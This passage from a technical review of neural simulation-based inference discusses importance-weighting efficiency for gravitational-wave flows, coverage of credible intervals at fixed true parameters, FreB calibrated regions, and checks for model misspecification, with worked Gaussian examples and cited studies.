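At most of these efficiencies, the weights guarantee nothing about the flow's own 90% regions, so astronomers have good reason to report the weighted draws. Efficiency falls as detectors are added, which Kofler and colleagues attribute to narrower posteriors that are harder for a flow to learn. Strong signals have the same effect. For the planned space-based detector LISA, *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) reports an efficiency of 50% for a source with a signal-to-noise ratio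 of about 87 and 12% for one at about 500. For another source it reports 0.05%, at which 20,000 draws would have an effective sample size of only ten.

Low efficiency can also make a later calibration test unreliable. Pinchbeck and colleagues tested their weighted posteriors on simulated signals and found some overconfidence in the tails, which they attribute to real detector noise that is not Gaussian. But the mean ESS in this test was 15, which is too low to represent the tails of a posterior, and this alone could make the tails look too thin.

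Any mistake in the likelihood also makes the weights wrong. Kofler and colleagues note that the 2022 study used the wrong correction factor for how it cut the data into segments, which probably lowered its efficiencies. An analyst who sees a low efficiency might blame the flow when the weights are wrong, and reweighting with the wrong likelihood can make a good posterior worse.

Reweighting flow draws can still be much faster than nested sampling. Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, inferred 21 parameters, including six possible deviations from general relativity. For two real events, their weighted posteriors agreed with nested sampling and took 38 minutes and 4.4 hours to compute, while nested sampling took 177 and 238 hours. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear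 star clusters* (2026) analyses most of a catalogue of events with reweighted flow draws and uses nested sampling for the rest.

### When the weights are unavailable

Like most MCMC references, the weights need a computable likelihood, which many simulators lack. An unbiased estimate of the likelihood, such as one from a particle filter, is enough in principle, but its noise makes the weights more uneven. A second network could learn the likelihood, but the weights would then correct the flow towards the posterior implied by that learned likelihood, which may also be wrong.

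Importance weighting also requires the density of each draw. Ordinary flows give this quickly and flow-matching models more slowly, but a diffusion sampler that adds noise at every step has no density that is easy to compute. Dax, Green and colleagues had this problem with the most accurate version of their network, which refines its draws iteratively, so they trained a small additional flow on 400,000 of its outputs to recover a density. An analyst can fit a new flow to draws from any sampler and reweight the new flow's draws, but a peak that the original sampler missed will usually be missing from the new flow too.

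## What does a passed check say about real data?

Calibration tests draw each true parameter from the prior and each dataset from the simulator. In a scientist's own analysis, the true parameter has one fixed value, and the data come from nature, which the simulator may describe poorly.

### Coverage at one true parameter

In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.163. Suppose we hold θ fixed and write the measurement as x = θ + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The interval then contains θ when |θ − ε| is at most 2.326, which has probability

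Φ(2.326 − θ) − Φ(−2.326 − θ).

The 90% credible interval contains the true value 98% of the time at θ = 0, 63% at θ = 2 and 25% at θ = 3. The prior pulls every estimate halfway towards zero, which raises coverage if the true value is near zero and lowers it if the true value is far away. Values beyond ±2 have less than 5% of the prior probability, so their low coverage has little effect on the average over the prior, which is still exactly 90%.

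Coverage at a fixed truth therefore does not, by itself, show whether an approximation is good or bad. For example, at θ = 0 the narrow flow's 90% intervals contain the truth 94% of the time, even though its standard deviation is only 0.8 times the correct one. To interpret such a number, the analyst has to know the exact posterior's coverage at the same value of θ.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that if the parameter has one fixed value, every prior with any spread is wrong, and there are always false hypotheses that often receive high posterior probability. When the true θ is 3, for example, the exact posterior gives the false statement "θ is below 2.5" a probability of at least 90% in 57% of datasets.

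More data weaken the prior's influence. At θ = 3, coverage rises from 25% with one measurement to 78% with ten and 89% with a hundred. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible intervals in a regular model with enough data have nearly the stated coverage at every parameter value.

### A cosmology study at fixed truth

*Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier, 2026) tested neural posteriors at a single true value of f_NL, a parameter that measures how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a Gaussian random field. The paper inferred f_NL from simulated maps of dark matter clumps, reduced to three sets of statistics: the power spectrum (7 numbers), the bispectrum (62 numbers) and wavelet coefficients (41 numbers).

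Their main method was neural ratio estimation, not a flow. They trained it on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300. They then compared its posteriors with those from a conventional analysis, which assumed a Gaussian likelihood, on 1,000 new simulations with f_NL = 0.

For the power spectrum, the two methods' posterior means had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the simulations. The correlation was only 0.48 for the standard deviations and −0.18 for the kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails are. The neural posteriors mostly had heavier tails and sharper peaks. The table shows how often each method's intervals contained the true value.

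| Data | Gaussian likelihood: 68% intervals | Gaussian likelihood: 95% intervals | Ratio estimation: 68% intervals | Ratio estimation: 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 71% | 97% | 58% | 93% |
| Bispectrum | 72% | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 71% | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Wavelet coefficients | 70% | 97% | 59% | 91% |
| All three | 73% | 98% | 60% | 91% |

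Each figure for the 68% intervals has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between the methods is not due to chance. Alokda and colleagues treat it only as a difference between methods, because even an exact posterior need not have 68% coverage at a fixed truth. They consider any of three conditions sufficient for coverage to match the credible level: a specially chosen prior, a large amount of data, or an approximately Gaussian posterior. The last is not sufficient, since the posterior in the running example is exactly Gaussian and has 25% coverage at θ = 3. However, their prior was flat, so it should have pulled the estimates very little. The 58% coverage for the power spectrum is therefore good evidence of an error in the network.

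The researchers also combined the power spectrum with the bispectrum. On average over the prior, more data cannot reduce the information about a parameter, and at a fixed truth they should usually narrow the posterior. With the Gaussian likelihood, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as each of the two separate posteriors in 84.3% of simulations. With ratio estimation, this happened in only 6.7%, or 19.8% when the researchers tuned the network on its loss instead of its SBC ranks. Yet the combined posteriors had passed SBC and TARP, the test based on distances from random points.

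The 68% intervals of these posteriors contained the truth only 62% of the time, so they were not too wide for the errors they made, although Alokda and colleagues call the posteriors underconfident. Intervals that are wider and still miss more often must tend to have worse centres. The network seems to have lost information, like the flow that used one measurement out of ten, and coverage tests on the parameter alone cannot detect such a loss. Training a second network on part of the data and comparing the widths can reveal it without a reference posterior.

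The passed tests were also less demanding than they sound. They used 200 simulations, which gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points at the 68% level. These were the validation simulations, and the researchers had chosen the main networks from 300 training configurations by how uniform their SBC ranks were. A good SBC result was therefore partly due to this selection.

The conventional analysis is an imperfect reference as well. Only the power spectrum passed all six of the study's tests for a Gaussian distribution, so comparisons for the other statistics are less reliable. The study used a flow only in an appendix, and only on the power spectrum. In that test, the flow and two kinds of ratio estimator all passed SBC and TARP, but their standard deviations differed, typically by up to 10–25%. The flow tended to give slightly narrower posteriors than the main method.

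### Regions with coverage at every parameter value

Some scientists need regions that contain the true parameter 90% of the time, whatever its value. Dax and colleagues give the example of particle physics, where the aim is to limit the rate of false discovery claims. They consider credible regions a better fit for astronomical events that happen once and about which scientists have good prior knowledge.

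The standard way to obtain such a guarantee is the *Neyman construction*. For each candidate value θ, the analyst works out which datasets would be typical if θ were true, and keeps θ if the observed data are among the most typical 90%. The kept values form a valid region whatever measure of typicality is used, but a poor measure makes the region large.

Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, use the learned posterior density as the measure. Their method, FreB, works as follows for 90% regions:

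1. Train q(θ|x) as usual.
2. Take new pairs of parameters and data, and compute the density q at each true parameter.
3. Fit a regression that estimates, for each θ, the value c(θ) that this density exceeds 90% of the time.
4. For the observed dataset x, keep every θ with q(θ|x) > c(θ).
5. Use further held-out pairs to estimate the regions' actual coverage at each θ.

The parameters in step 2 need not come from the prior, but they must cover the range of interest. An HPD region uses a separate density threshold for each dataset, the simple conformal correction uses one threshold for all datasets, and FreB uses a threshold that depends on the parameter value.

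The table compares 90% regions in the Gaussian example. The ordinary confidence interval is x ± 1.645, which ignores the prior.

| 90% region | Coverage at θ = 0 | Coverage at θ = 2 | Coverage at θ = 3 | Length at x = 0 | Length at x = 3 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credible interval | 98% | 63% | 25% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Narrow flow's credible interval | 94% | 44% | 13% | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
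| Ordinary confidence interval | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| FreB, from the exact posterior | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.56 | 3.72 | 2.81 |

The FreB region is shorter than the ordinary interval when the data agree with the prior and longer when they do not. Carzon and colleagues prove that its average size is the smallest possible for a valid region when the training parameters have the same distribution as the real parameters.

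The narrow flow would give the same FreB regions as the exact posterior, because its error does not change how datasets rank by the density they give each θ. A network that always returns the prior gives θ the same density for every dataset, so FreB could never exclude any value of θ. FreB therefore corrects the coverage of a poor posterior but cannot restore information the network has lost.

In their first application, Carzon and colleagues inferred the energy and direction of gamma rays from simulated particle showers. They trained a flow-matching model on showers from a source like the Crab Nebula. The model's 90% HPD regions contained the true values 86% of the time for that source, 81% for a second source and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal with more high-energy rays.

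For the Crab Nebula, the test showers had the same distribution as the training showers, so an exact posterior would have had 90% coverage, and the shortfall points to an error in the network. The further drop for the other sources comes largely from the change in energies, which would have affected an exact posterior's coverage too. After the FreB correction, coverage was about 90% for all three sources.

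Their second application used flows to infer five properties of a star under two models of the Milky Way. For one example star, the 90% HPD regions from both flows had almost no chance of containing the true properties. The FreB regions had close to 90% coverage under both models. The HPD regions' low coverage does not show that the flows were inaccurate, because even the exact posterior in the Gaussian example has only 0.4% coverage at θ = 5.

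FreB's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration pairs. Delaunoy notes that such methods assume a perfectly trained regression, while the classical alternative of simulating on a fine grid of parameter values can take a lot of computation. The calibration data must also follow the same likelihood as the real data, so if they come from the simulator, the guarantee depends on the simulator being correct.

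Real calibration data remove that dependence, but few fields have them. In a third application, Carzon and colleagues trained a flow mainly on spectra of giant stars, and its regions almost never contained the properties of stars like the Sun. They then calibrated the flow with real stars whose properties a more precise survey had measured. Coverage rose to about 90%, but the regions grew larger for the kinds of star that were rare in training.

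### When no simulation resembles the data

A flow learns only from simulated datasets. In the Gaussian example, about two in 100,000 simulated measurements lie beyond ±6, so the training loss hardly depends on the network's output there. If that output stopped changing beyond x = 6, the network would return N(3, 1/2) for a real measurement of 8, whereas the posterior under the model is N(4, 1/2). The network's 90% interval would contain 59% of that posterior's probability, even though the network could pass every test on simulated data.

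MCMC does not have this problem because it evaluates the likelihood of the observed data. Kühmichel and colleagues write that a sampler that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. When the observed data fall outside a flow's training data, the flow's output depends partly on the network's architecture and may not correspond to a Bayesian update under any model.

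Even the exact posterior can mislead if the model is wrong. Suppose the Gaussian example has 100 measurements and the true noise standard deviation is twice what the model assumes. The model's exact 90% intervals then contain the true parameter only 59% of the time, and more data do not help. As *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, the posterior concentrates on the single "least bad" parameter value as data accumulate, however poor the fit.

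The model may therefore be wrong, the approximation to its posterior may be wrong, or both. The two faults need different remedies.

### Measuring the distance from the simulations

The usual first check is whether the real dataset looks like the simulated ones. Raw data are often too large to compare directly, so analysts compare the outputs of the summary network, s = h(x). Li and colleagues compute the *Mahalanobis distance*,

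D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the summaries of simulated datasets. They flag a real dataset if its distance is greater than that of 95% of the simulated ones.

Li and colleagues' check would flag about 5% of the real datasets if they had all come from the model. It flagged 1,313 of 8,526 mouse datasets (15%) and 1,502 of 15,000 human decision datasets (10%), so some of the real data differed from the simulations. But a flag does not mean that the flow has failed. In the Gaussian example, the check would flag every measurement beyond ±2.77, yet if a flow were trained on 100,000 simulations, thousands of them would fall in that range. Li and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better posterior.

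Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use MMD, the kernel distance, instead. They add a term to the training loss that gives the summaries of simulated data a standard Gaussian distribution. After training, they measure the distance between the summaries of real and simulated data and compare it with the distances that occur by chance between sets of simulations.

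The summary network determines what this check can detect. In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues inferred two Gaussian means from 100 observations. Two summaries are enough for this task because the posterior depends only on the two averages. A network with two summaries could not detect data with the wrong noise level, but its posterior lost little accuracy. A network with four summaries detected the wrong noise level, but its posterior became less accurate. The extra summaries evidently responded to features of the data that had not varied in this way during the flow's training.

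The smaller network appeared robust in that it stayed close to the posterior of the assumed model, but that posterior is overconfident when the real noise is larger than assumed.

### What the distance reveals about the error

In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues measured how well the distance predicts errors in the posterior. They trained a flow on a model of human decision times and tested it on four kinds of simulated data, with 100 datasets of each kind. Three kinds had 10% of their observations replaced by fast guesses, slow responses or both. As a reference, they used Stan to take 4,000 draws per dataset from the posterior under the uncontaminated model. The table gives median MMD values.

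| Test data | Distance between flow and MCMC | Distance between real and simulated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two distances rank the four cases here in the same order, but they did not in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The flow had to infer 20 features of handwriting style and had trained only on the digits 0 to 4. In the version where the flow was also given the digit's label, the summary distance was 0.03 for ordinary images of familiar digits, 0.17 for unusually extreme styles of those digits, and 2.47 for the unfamiliar digit 9. The errors in the inferred style were 0.12, 0.90 and 0.69, respectively. The summary distance therefore helped detect unusual images but did not reliably indicate how large the error would be.

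The check can also have little power when there is only one real dataset. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to a model of the first weeks of COVID-19 in Germany. The real data, a single time series, lay well within the range of the simulations, and they concluded that the model was well specified. But when they tested single time series from models that lacked one component, the check detected a missing stage of infection only 63% of the time and a missing model of case reporting 79% of the time. With five series, it almost always detected both.

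*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes a method that corrects the summaries only when an MMD test rejects the data, with a false-alarm rate that the analyst sets in advance. Because the test has limited power, it sometimes missed mild contamination, and the method left the summaries uncorrected.

Disagreement between networks is another warning sign. Good networks trained on the same simulations should give similar posteriors for data like those simulations, but training does not force them to agree on other data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) reports that networks with similar validation losses gave clearly different posteriors for the real galaxy data. The real data also lay outside the simulations in a simple linear projection, which proves that they lay outside in the full space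 too. However, data can look ordinary in every projection the analyst tries and still be unusual.

### Separating a wrong model from a wrong approximation

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether the fitted model can reproduce the data. The analyst draws parameters from the learned posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and compares these datasets with the real one. In the Gaussian example with x = 8, new measurements simulated from the exact posterior follow N(4, 1.5), so the real measurement is 3.3 standard deviations from their mean. With the faulty network's posterior, N(3, 1/2), the distance is 4.1 standard deviations. The check fails in both cases, so a failure does not show whether the model alone is at fault or the network is too.

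Schmitt and colleagues regard these checks as only an indirect test of the model, because the checks depend on the posterior being right. They also found that posteriors from a wrong model can look legitimate. Posterior SBC, by contrast, tests only the computation, not the model.

If the likelihood is available, comparing the flow with MCMC on the real dataset can help distinguish a poor approximation from a wrong model. When the chains pass their diagnostics and the flow agrees with them, the approximation is probably good, and a failed predictive check suggests that the model is wrong. When the flow disagrees with them, it is probably wrong for this dataset. In the decision-time experiment, the flow and MCMC matched almost perfectly on clean data but diverged on contaminated data, although both were supposed to return the posterior under the same model.

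Replacing the flow's draws with MCMC draws would correct the approximation in that experiment, but the assumed model would still treat inattentive guesses as genuine decisions. Importance weighting has the same limitation because it also targets that model's posterior.

Comparing a flow with MCMC is a valid check only if both assume the same model. Sun and colleagues compared a gravitational-wave flow trained on signals with noise bursts with MCMC under a likelihood that assumed steady Gaussian noise. On clean signals, both were well calibrated. On signals with noise bursts, the flow passed the calibration test and MCMC failed. For one such signal, where the true spin of the smaller black hole was 0.03, the 68% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.53 for MCMC and from −0.48 to 0.81 for the flow. An analyst who treated MCMC as the reference would have wrongly concluded that the flow's interval was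 too wide.

This also illustrates the simplest remedy, which is to add the missing feature to the simulator. If its form is unknown, the analyst can train on simulations with artificial outliers, which, as Kühmichel and colleagues note, gives up some accuracy for robustness. Other methods estimate the mismatch from the real data:

- *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes methods that allow an error in each summary statistic and estimate which ones the simulator cannot reproduce.
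- O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learn the error model from many real observations whose true parameters are unknown.

All these methods change the posterior that the network is trained to approximate. MCMC under the original model is then no longer the right reference, and calibration tests have to use simulations that include the assumed errors.

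The most direct test of a real analysis is an independent measurement of the same quantity. In *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements*, Seyed Mahmoud, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) pressed a small ball into thin aluminium specimens and used flow matching to infer the metal's stiffness and yield strength. Separate tensile tests on the same sheet had given a stiffness of 70 GPa and a yield strength of 157 MPa, which they did not use in the inference. With the force measurements alone, the posteriors were broad. Adding camera measurements of how the surface deformed made them narrower and moved them towards the tensile values.

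Such a comparison tests the simulator and the network together. However, specimens from one sheet all share nearly the same true values, so testing many of them would measure coverage only near those values. To estimate average coverage at the 90% level with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the researchers would need about 100 different materials, chosen to represent the prior.
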